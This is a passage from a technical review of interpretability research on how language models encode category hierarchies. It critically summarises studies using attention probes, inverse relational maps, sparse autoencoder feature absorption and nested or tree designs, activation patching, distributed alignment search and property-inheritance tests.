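Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, looked at BERT's attention instead. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and each head scores how much one word draws on another. They compared true sentences such as "I like ravens and other animals" with two kinds of false ones, such as "I like ravens and other people" and "I like ravens and other crows". "People" is about as general as "animals", while "crows" is similar in meaning to "ravens". A linear classifier given 144 attention scores per sentence identified the sentence type 75% of the time, against 33% for guessing. It separated true sentences from the "people" type with 88% accuracy and from the "crows" type with 84%.

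Similarity alone can't explain these results, because ravens and crows are very similar. But the classifier may have detected odd sentences. Regneri and colleagues reply that it also told the two false types apart, with 85% accuracy, although both types are about equally odd. They conclude that the difference must lie in the level of abstraction. However, the two types also differ in similarity, because a raven is much more like a crow than like a person. The experiment therefore shows that attention depends on the relation between the nouns, but not that it depends on generality itself.

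### The map from child to parent

Sakata and colleagues build on a method from *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) rather than training a classifier on labels. The method starts from the model's own computation because Chanin and colleagues worry that an ordinary probe will pick up features that merely accompany a concept. For instance, a probe for cities in France might respond to French spelling.

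Take a prompt in which the item is Osaka and the answer is Japan. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer, and let o be the average hidden state over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues use layers 12 and 21. The model gets from s to o through many nonlinear steps, but for small changes in s the result is approximately

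o ≈ W s + b

The matrix W is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. Sakata and colleagues average W and b over eight examples separately for each depth and domain, so there is one map from cities to countries, another from countries to regions, and so on.

To get a concept vector, they run the map backwards:

v = W†(o − b)

Averaging v over examples with the same parent and scaling it to length 1 gives a direction in the space of the children's vectors. For Japan, this direction should point towards Osaka, Tokyo and other places in the country. W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which reverses only the strongest effects of W, because an exact inverse magnifies noise. Suppose W doubles the first number in s and multiplies the second by 0.01. The exact inverse would divide the second number by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the parent's vector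 would become an error of 1 in the child's. The low-rank version avoids this by dropping the second number.

To get a vector for Egypt, the method applies the inverse map to the model's hidden states for the word "Egypt". The map can be fitted on other continents, so this design suits the held-out test. For places, Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They split the other four domains the same way, at the top of the tree.

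The hierarchy of places has 5 continents, 22 regions, 263 countries and 27,971 cities. Candidates for people and organisations came from GPT-5, and only those with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, were kept. The organisms follow Linnaean classification, and the research topics come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. The four models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 8B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

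### Accuracy and intervention success

Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's vector has the largest inner product with the child's hidden state. The interventions swap the true parent's vector for another parent's at every layer, and succeed if the new parent becomes more probable than the original. For example, Sakata and colleagues made Japan more probable than India for Silvassa, and soccer player more probable than baseball player for Hank Aaron, but basketball player remained the more probable parent for LeBron James.

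They compared the method with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and with a simple average of the hidden states of each parent's children. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy, were:

| Domain | Accuracy: inverse map | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: average | Interventions: inverse map | Interventions: SVM | Interventions: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
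| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The inverse map scored highest in every comparison, although the SVM had the advantage of training on part of the test data. Sakata and colleagues allowed this because an SVM can't predict a label that is missing from its training data. The inverse map's scores are much more impressive than those of Cao and colleagues, but the task is also easier in some ways. The method only has to find the best match among the candidate parents, without recognising that the relation is one of parent and child.

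Larger models did not do better. On the examples shared by all four models, Llama 3.2 3B was at least as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B in every domain. Interventions were weakest on Qwen3 14B overall, with success rates of 0.28 for people and 0.12 for organisms in the main experiment. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind the model's predictions may not be linear.

Their own results with another prompt suggest a different explanation. When they replaced the main prompt, a multiple-choice question, with short prompts of the form "X is a", the success rates for Qwen3 14B rose to 0.78 for people and 0.47 for organisms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for people rose from 0.64 to 0.92, while accuracy stayed almost the same. So the intervention scores depend heavily on the prompt. The simple average also did better with the short prompts, and then beat the inverse map on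 Qwen3 14B for both places and organisms.

Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of the inverse map, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. Accuracy and intervention success peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in a hidden state. They conclude that hierarchical information occupies a fairly small subspace. But this range is probably not specific to hierarchy, because Chanin and colleagues used a rank of 192 for a set of relations that includes adjective superlatives, such as "angry" and "angriest".

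### Moving a map to another domain

If models had a general operation for going up one level, a map fitted to people should also work for places. Sakata and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs of domains, but intervention success fell sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked.

A vector can classify well without affecting the model's answer. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state differ between Egyptian and Libyan cities, but later layers use only one of them to predict the country. A vector along the other number would sort the cities correctly, but adding it to the hidden state would not change the predicted country.

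The cross-domain accuracy may also arise simply because the hidden states for "Cairo" and "Egypt" are already similar, in which case many different maps could preserve enough of the similarity to match them. Sakata and colleagues do not report how well the matching works with a random map or no map, which would be a useful control.

The failed interventions are the more informative result. They fit the findings of Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied linear maps of this kind to the subjects of every other relation and found that they extracted broad properties rather than distinct relations. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both extract a country. So the map from cities to countries probably extracts the country rather than moving an arbitrary item up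 one level.

### Errors at one level

The readout can be wrong at one level and right at the others. It put Leping in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia and Asia. Similarly, it classes the New York Times Company as a consumer goods company instead of a media company, but still gets "company" right. Errors can also occur only at the broadest level. The readout correctly places a topic on information retrieval under information systems and then computer science, but puts it in the social sciences instead of the physical sciences.

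However, the three answers for Leping may not come from the same hidden state. Sakata and colleagues define each map as running from a node to its direct parent, so the map to regions takes a country as its input. If they followed this definition here, "Eastern Asia" was read from the hidden state for China, not Leping, and the example combines three separate results. Upper levels are also easier to get right by chance, since there are only 5 continents but well over 100 countries. The team gives examples of each error pattern but doesn't report how common each one is.

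### Whether depth itself is encoded

Sakata and colleagues examined how the concept vectors are arranged using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors spread the most. The vectors for places clustered by continent, and within a cluster, the first two components often separated the vectors by depth. The other domains looked similar. This resembles the pattern that Nava and Wyart derived from word statistics, in which some directions distinguish branches and others mark the level.

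But vectors at different depths come from different maps. The vector for Egypt comes from the map between cities and countries, and the one for Northern Africa comes from the map between countries and regions. Any difference between the two maps would shift all the vectors at one depth together, even if the model had no representation of depth.

A second comparison has a similar weakness. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the domains by growing balls around the points in each set and recording when clusters merged and loops formed. By this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. However, the hierarchical sets consist of concept vectors of length 1, while the ordinary nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model. The hierarchical sets may resemble each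 other partly because they were processed in the same way.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained a probe directly on depth, using BERT's hidden states to predict how deep nouns and verbs sit in WordNet. The predicted and true depths had a rank correlation of 0.88, and the probe needed only 19 of the 1,024 dimensions. For randomly generated trees, the correlation was about 0.13. However, WordNet's verb trees are much shallower than its noun trees, so a probe that only distinguished nouns from verbs would already do fairly well. The probe could also have memorised the depths of common words, since each has the same depth every time it appears.

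In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small trees with randomly numbered nodes, unrelated to word meanings, and asked for the path from one node to another. Probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root could estimate the distance between nodes in trees with three or four levels. Estimates of depth transferred poorly, with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can compute distance from the nodes themselves but needs a stable reference to the root to compute depth.

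If the same is true of taxonomies, a model could represent that animal is broader than owl without placing either on a scale that also applies to Africa and Cairo. Researchers could test this by training a depth probe on places and applying it to organisms, using the same procedure at every level. None of these studies reports such a test.

### Only facts the models already knew

Sakata and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to keep only the facts that each model got right. Chanin and colleagues had used a similar filter, reasoning that a wrong answer means the model lacks the knowledge and the example would only add noise. This makes sense for studying how models represent what they know, but it removes the cases in which a model might know the continent but not the country. Some facts that the models were unsure of probably remain, because a guess among five options is right about one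 time in five, but the data contain no measure of confidence that would identify them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed 2,934 of the 27,971 cities and more than half of the 4,464 research topics. The removed cities would be a good place to look for partial knowledge. Researchers could fit a map directly from cities to continents, using cities the model knows, and apply it to cities whose country the model gets wrong. If the map gave the right continent more often than the wrong country alone would predict, the hidden states would contain general knowledge that does not depend on the specific answer.

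## Broad and narrow features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, unlike a probe, which can detect only categories that a researcher has labelled in advance. If an SAE produces one feature for fruit and another for apples, the two levels may therefore come from the model itself. They may also come from the SAE's training, which favors some arrangements of general and specific features over others.

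### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of activations, one for each feature, and sets the negative ones to 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a charge for activity at a price of λ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also describe a common variant that drops the charge and keeps only the k largest activations. Either way, the SAE has to describe each hidden state with few features, although its dictionary is large. One SAE that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained on Gemma 2 2B for *Learning Multi-Level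 Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* has 65,536 features, of which about 40 are active on an average token.

The size of an SAE's dictionary, which the researcher chooses, affects how general its features are. A small dictionary may have a single feature for punctuation marks. A larger one can replace it with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and the direction for punctuation then exists only as a component of each. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. According to earlier work that Bussmann and colleagues cite, when an SAE is doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's features stand for new concepts, and the rest resemble features of the smaller one.

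### Why general features develop gaps

Suppose a model adds a vector *f* to the hidden state for any fruit, and also adds a vector *a* for apples. Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. For simplicity, assume the hidden state is *f* + *a* for "apple" and just *f* for other fruit.

The obvious dictionary has one feature for f and one for a, so "apple" needs two active features. Another dictionary has one feature for f and one for the combined vector f + a, so "apple" needs only one. Both reconstruct every hidden state perfectly, so the training objective favors the second, which has a lower sparsity penalty. But the fruit feature in the second dictionary must be inactive on apples, because otherwise the reconstruction would contain f twice, so it now represents only fruit other than apples.

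Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and proved that the cost falls steadily as absorption increases. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. On apples, the fruit feature has an activation of 1 − δ, and the apple feature has an activation of 1 and supplies the missing δf. If apples occur with probability p and other fruit with probability q, the average total activation is

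p(2 − δ) + q

If apples make up 10% of inputs and other fruit 20%, absorption lowers the average total activation from 0.4 to 0.3. The proof allows the apple feature's vector to grow longer. In an SAE that fixes all vectors at length 1, absorption still lowers the total activation on apples, but only from 2 to about 1.41.

The saving depends on the hierarchy, because if a could occur without f, the combined feature would add fruit to hidden states that contain none. In a simulation with four concepts, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another. A weaker form appeared even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

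### A silent feature for the letter S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answer is always known. Starting with S is a more general property than being the word "short", because "short" always starts with S, although the two properties don't form a taxonomy.

One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another feature fired on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. A linear probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the hidden state, and the model could still name it. The "short" feature contained a small component along the probe's direction for S. This component was about a fifth as large as the main S feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

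The team then ablated the "short" feature by setting its activation to 0, and the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they removed the component for S from that feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S even though the feature for S was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count of cases is probably too low, because it includes only those where the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature dominates. The tests also covered only first letters, so they provide little evidence about taxonomies.

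In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found an example closer to a category. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, Lily and Sue had their own features, and the general feature no longer fired on them. Someone who saw only the larger SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a girl's name.

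### When one feature replaces a family

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect, in which features for apples, bananas and pears collapse into a single feature for fruit. They calculate when this would be more efficient than keeping the features separate.

In their model, a family has a parent vector v of length 1. The vector for child i is v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ also has length 1 and is at right angles to v and to the corresponding vectors of the other children. The residual scale α therefore measures how much the children differ from one another. If k children are active at once, the hidden state is the sum of their vectors. The SAE pays λ for each active feature, however strong its activation, and the model compares two options:

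- With a feature for each child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λk.
- With only a parent feature, the charge is λ, but the reconstruction misses k residuals of squared length α², so the cost is λ + α²k.

The parent feature is cheaper once λ is above

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

For k = 3 and α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with the child features and 1.05 with the parent feature. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the SAE should merge the family.

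Neither option gives one feature for fruit and another for what is special about apples. Each child vector already contains v, so the child features have fully absorbed the parent in Chanin's sense. Merging can reduce the loss only when several children of the same parent are active in the same hidden state. When only one is active, its own feature gives a loss of λ, which is always less than the λ + α² from merging.

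The formula predicted the crossover to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings, but that check compared the two costs directly. SAEs trained on artificial data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

In a test on real SAEs, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran families of nouns from WordNet through Pythia-160m, a small research model. They had preregistered the prediction that the higher a family's boundary, the less often its members would share the same strongest feature. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute this to family size, because a single feature is more likely to be the strongest for a large share of a family by chance when the family is small.

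They then devised a different measure. It takes how closely the SAE's features match the direction that a family shares, and subtracts how closely they match the directions of its children on average. This gap should be smaller for families with a higher boundary. After choosing the details on one set of families, the team froze them and applied them to new families. The correlations, controlling for family size, were:

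| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New | −0.605 | −0.914 |

The first set had 50 families. The second had 75 usable families at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. The team also built 500 sets of false families by swapping in children from elsewhere, and none gave correlations as strong as the real families did.

The result held up on new families, but it is weaker evidence for the boundary than it appears. Once family size is fixed, the formula ranks families only by α². The correlations therefore mean that the SAE favours the shared direction more in families whose members are alike, which one might expect without any theory of a boundary. The experiments used a single SAE for each layer, so they did not test whether a real family merges as λ rises. The measure also uses the family's average direction at layer 6 but a principal component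 at layer 11, where the average did no better than it did for false families.

Adding a family's parent direction to the hidden states at layer 6 made the model favour the parent category slightly more, and adding a child direction had an equally large effect. The SAE's dictionary reflects the family, but this intervention could not separate the parent level from the child level.

### Features for hypernyms and hyponyms

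Researchers can also look for features that mark the relation between two words, rather than a feature for each category. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp looked for such features in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms) and 1,000 unrelated pairs, all placed in sentences such as "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

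A linear probe predicted the relation from the hidden states, averaged over the sentence. Its accuracy at the best layer rose with model size, from 0.54 in Pythia to 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.75 in Llama for hypernyms, and from 0.58 to 0.64 and 0.84 for hyponyms. Antonyms were easiest, at 0.98 in Llama, and synonyms were hardest, at 0.74. Random guessing among the five classes would give an accuracy of 0.2.

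Diera and Scherp then swapped the two words and inverted the label, so that a hypernym pair became a hyponym pair. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on the original hypernym pairs, but from 0.89 to 0.65 on the original hyponym pairs. The smaller models had similar gaps. If the probe relied only on which word is broader, the swap should have affected both sets equally. It may have learned something about the kinds of words in each set. The labels are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about word order. "Dog" comes before "animal" in its first example of a hypernym pair, but after it in the example for the swap test.

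Next, they used existing SAEs with 32,768 features and picked the few hundred features that the probe weighted most heavily for each relation. They added these features to sentences with unrelated words, and separately ablated them in sentences where the relation held. The table gives the results for Llama. The margin is the probe's score for the right relation minus its highest score for any other relation, in standardised units.

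| Relation | Features added: gain in share classed as the relation | Features ablated: change in margin | Features ablated: share that lost the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
| Antonyms | 0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hypernyms | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hyponyms | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |

Adding features worked about equally well for hypernyms and hyponyms, but ablating them reduced the margin five times as much for hyponyms. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, across many features, and hyponymy in a compact set. The smaller models had the same asymmetry. Ablation reduced the margin by 0.08 for hypernyms and 0.29 for hyponyms in GPT-2, and by 0.10 and 0.36 in Pythia. Adding features had little effect on GPT-2, however. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect.

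The asymmetry is much smaller in the last column, where 35% of hypernym pairs and 41% of hyponym pairs lost their label. More importantly, Diera and Scherp measured only the probe's answers, not the model's output. They picked the features that matter most to the probe, so it is not surprising that changing those features changes its answers. Chanin's ablations, by contrast, changed the scores that the model itself gave to the possible answers. Diera and Scherp's result suggests that hypernymy is harder to remove from the hidden states, but not that Llama needs either set of features to tell which of two words is broader.

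### Designs with built-in levels

Since the ordinary cost discourages separate general and specific features, several groups have changed the SAE so that it keeps both.

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and reconstructs each hidden state several times, first with only the earliest features and then with larger and larger sets. In their main experiment the sets contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features, and the loss added up the errors of all five reconstructions. Suppose a fruit feature is in the first set and an apple feature first appears in the third. The first two reconstructions have no apple feature, so the fruit feature must fire on apples or the error will be large. The apple feature then only has to add what is specific to apples.

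With about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard SAE spread the information over three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the hidden states (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In the model trained on children's stories, the feature for female words again fired on "Lily", alongside a separate feature for that name.

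Fixing the parent in place could also make the SAE less likely to learn features for individual children. By Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' reasoning, a feature for one child is then worth learning only if α² is greater than λ. In the example with three children, the SAE would stop representing the differences between them at λ = 0.25 instead of 0.375. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training also does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

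Unlike a Matryoshka SAE, the design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, records which feature is the parent of which. Inspired by Park and colleagues' geometry, it gives each high-level feature its own small SAE with 16 or 64 low-level features. The small SAE runs only when its high-level feature is active, and it contributes at most one low-level feature at a time.

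They trained it on a billion hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed them better than a standard SAE with the same number of high-level features, using little extra compute, and had less absorption on the first-letter test. It also relied less on separate features for each language. They compared the eight strongest features on the last token of an English sentence with the eight strongest on the last token of its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

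However, the levels in this SAE are not always levels of generality. A high-level feature for marriage has low-level features for divorce, engagement and marriage, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. A high-level feature for airports has one low-level feature for American airports, which are a kind of airport, and another for the word "airport" itself. Stanford comes under the Bay Area, but it is a part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. The design requires only that a low-level feature be useful when the high-level one is active.

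Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can be misleading. By this test, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to fire weakly on those words. Another feature, active on 20% of tokens and with no clear meaning, counted as a parent of many unrelated features.

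They therefore add a second condition, that the vectors of both parent and child must align with the direction of a linear probe trained to detect when the child feature fires. The political feature fails this condition because the time feature's vector has little in common with it. The second condition isn't enough by itself either, because a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with a Monday feature than the time feature did.

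Tree SAE assigns each feature a parent, or the root, and lets it fire only when its parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the features down to each level must reconstruct the hidden state by themselves, which pushes parent and child to share a direction. During training, the method moves unused features to parents that still leave large errors. On GPT-2, it produced more pairs that met both conditions than a Matryoshka or standard SAE did, with about as little absorption as the Matryoshka SAE. The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAE, because it is trained to meet those two conditions. Some of its pairs still fail them, and it leaves more features unused than the other designs.

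Success on artificial hierarchies does not reliably predict success on language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, each chosen to explain what the earlier ones did not. Cao, Nhat and colleagues reported that this SAE recovered an artificial hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct, but had more absorption and splitting than a standard SAE on GPT-2.

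### From a tree of features to a tree in the model

These designs make SAEs easier to interpret, but they make it harder to infer what the model itself represents. A Tree SAE is built so that a child feature can't fire without its parent, so this pattern isn't evidence about GPT-2. The meanings of the paired features are better evidence. The design doesn't require a feature for companies to have children for particular kinds of company, so such pairs suggest that the hidden states contain related directions. A control would be to train the same SAE on artificial hidden states that are spread out like the real ones but have no hierarchy, and count how many convincing pairs appear.

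Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a convincing pair of broad and narrow features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out that feature hierarchies have no accepted requirements and that most evaluations rely on selected examples. They compared current designs on images and found that both complete and partial absorption still damaged the hierarchies.

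A missing feature is even weaker evidence than a convincing pair. The case of "short" shows that a model can use a general property while the SAE's feature for it does not fire. The SAE may also fail to capture the property, since the SAEs in Bussmann's comparison left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Specific features can also be missing because, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues show, each feature in a basic SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If the hidden states for apples lie in the middle of those for other fruit, no single feature can pick out the apples, however clearly the model distinguishes them.

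The order of features in a Matryoshka SAE mixes generality with frequency, so it is not purely a scale of abstraction. Features come early if they reduce the reconstruction error across many inputs, so a narrow concept that is common in the training text could come before a broad one that is rare.

A feature's activation doesn't measure the model's confidence either. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the general concept was equally strong whether it occurred alone or with the specific one. The general feature's activation was 1.00 in the first case but 0.22 in the second, because the specific feature supplied the rest. If a fruit feature fires weakly on "apple", the model may still represent with full confidence that an apple is a fruit.

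## Changing activations to test whether category structure is used

Since a successful probe does not show that the model uses a category, researchers also change hidden states and watch the output. Sakata and colleagues did this by adding and subtracting concept vectors. In activation patching, researchers instead copy a hidden state from another run, so the inserted vector is one that the model really produces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. An example in *PatchLens* (2026) has three steps:

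1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position, overwrite the hidden state with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If "Paris" becomes more likely, that hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information is at another layer or position. Researchers usually repeat the third step for many layers and positions.

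### Whether specific concepts come first

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used patching to look for the layers where models store general and specific concepts. They took nouns for animals, foods and trees from WordNet and had xAI's language model Grok-3 arrange them into hierarchies. They ran the resulting 892 prompts, which covered 241 concepts, on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

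One of the prompts is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The team saved the hidden state for "turmeric", ran the model on "The color of a cherry is", and put the saved state in place of the one for "cherry". The effect of the patch at layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = z(patched at ℓ) − z(unpatched)

where z is the model's score for the answer "yellow" before it converts scores to probabilities. They then took the five layers with the largest effects and averaged the layer numbers, with weights proportional to exp(Δ). They call this average the centre of gravity. For example, if the effects at layers 8 to 12 are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the centre of gravity is 9.1. A concept's value is the mean over the nouns grouped under it.

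Finally, they compared each general concept with the concepts directly below it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more specific concept had the lower centre of gravity:

| Model | Animals | Foods | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

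Almeida and colleagues summarise their results by saying that specific concepts came first in around 61 to 78% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, but six of the 18 results fall outside that range. A test that counts only which concept came first was significant for 14 of the 18 results, and a test that also considers the size of the differences was significant for 16.

The evidence is weaker than these tests suggest. The tree results come from 45 pairs that share only six general concepts, so one unusual general concept affects seven or eight pairs, but the tests treat the pairs as independent. For Llama 2, the general concept came first in 78% of the tree pairs, and the p-value was 0.999 because the test looked only for the opposite order. The team suggests that the tree hierarchy is too flat, but the same hierarchy gave the highest figure in the table for Gemma 2 9B.

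A bigger problem is that the patched answers are properties such as colours. The experiment measures where a patch can make the model answer "yellow", but the model may represent turmeric as a spice or a food somewhere else. The source prompt in this example also contains the word "yellow", so the hidden state for "turmeric" could have picked up the colour from the sentence.

The centre of gravity is also doubtful evidence of where a concept is stored. Patching at the first layer is much like replacing "cherry" with "turmeric" in the prompt, which should change the answer no matter where the model stores its knowledge of turmeric. Patching in late layers should do little, because the model has already copied the relevant information from the noun to the end of the prompt. The measure may therefore reflect how early the model extracts a noun's properties. Word frequency could influence that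 timing, and the team found an association between frequency and order in six of the 12 combinations it checked.

Grok-3 also wrote the prompts and answers. One person checked them and corrected fewer than 4% of the answers, so plain errors are probably not a serious problem. But the team chose Grok's hierarchies over WordNet's because they looked more natural, so the study's levels of generality partly reflect how one language model classifies things. A more direct experiment would patch the activations for "turmeric" into "A cherry is a kind of" and compare the layers at which "spice" and "food" become more likely.

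The team also patched single attention heads. The specific concept then came first in 0% to 80% of pairs, and they infer that models spread concepts over many heads.

### Swapping part of a hidden state

Patching a whole hidden state from Tokyo into Paris moves the country, the continent and the language together. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a part of the hidden state that carries only one of them. It learns a few directions at right angles to each other and changes the hidden state only along those directions. If they form the rows of a matrix W, the patched state is

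h_new = h_base + WᵀW(h_source − h_base)

For example, if the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8), a base state of (4, −3) has an inner product of 0 with it, and a source state of (3, 4) has an inner product of 5. The patched state is (7, 1), which has the source's value of 5 along the direction and keeps the base's component at right angles to it. Training adjusts W, but not the model, until the swaps produce the answers the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

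In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used DAS to test whether a city's country and continent can change separately in Llama 2 7B. They ran a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced part of its activations with values from "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the part for the continent should change the answer to "Asia". Swapping the part for the country should make the model place Paris in Japan but leave the continent as "Europe". If the country can change without changing the continent, the model doesn't simply work out the continent from the country when it answers.

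With ordinary DAS, swapping the directions for any attribute of a city tended to change the continent too. Also training the directions to leave the other attributes unchanged removed most of this interference for the continent, but country and language remained hard to separate. For the country, the share of answers about other attributes that stayed the same after the swap rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

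So Llama 2's hidden states can represent a city's country and continent separately, which a model would need to do to be sure of one and unsure of the other. It is less certain that the model keeps them separate in normal use, because the separation appeared only when training rewarded it. Huang and colleagues also used only cities that the model knew well, with 97% accuracy across the prompts, so the experiment did not test cases where the model was unsure.

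Their results also show that decoding an attribute can be much easier than changing it without affecting others. At layer 7, a linear probe identified the continent of new cities with 96% accuracy and the country with 78%. But across all the kinds of items they tested, swapping the directions found by a probe-based method scored only 48.8% on a measure that averages changing the right attribute and preserving the others. Copying the whole hidden state scored 40.5%, and the improved version of DAS scored 60.1%. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a newer method still did worse than DAS on the continent, country and language of cities.

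### Taxonomy or similarity

If told that dogs are "daxable," an invented property, most people would say that corgis are daxable too, because corgis are dogs. Psychologists call this property inheritance and disagree about how people do it. In a 1998 study, Steven Sloman found that people extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. People may be judging how similar the two categories are instead of consulting a taxonomy.

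Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models such questions. They paired 44 general categories with 2,016 members and an equal number of non-members. Half the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and the other half were as different as possible. They measured similarity in two ways, with vectors for word senses and with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

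The models inherited properties along taxonomic lines in 79 to 90% of cases, but similarity also mattered. Gemma 2 9B gave these probabilities of "yes" to questions about garden tools:

| Category | Garden tool? | Similarity to garden tool | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

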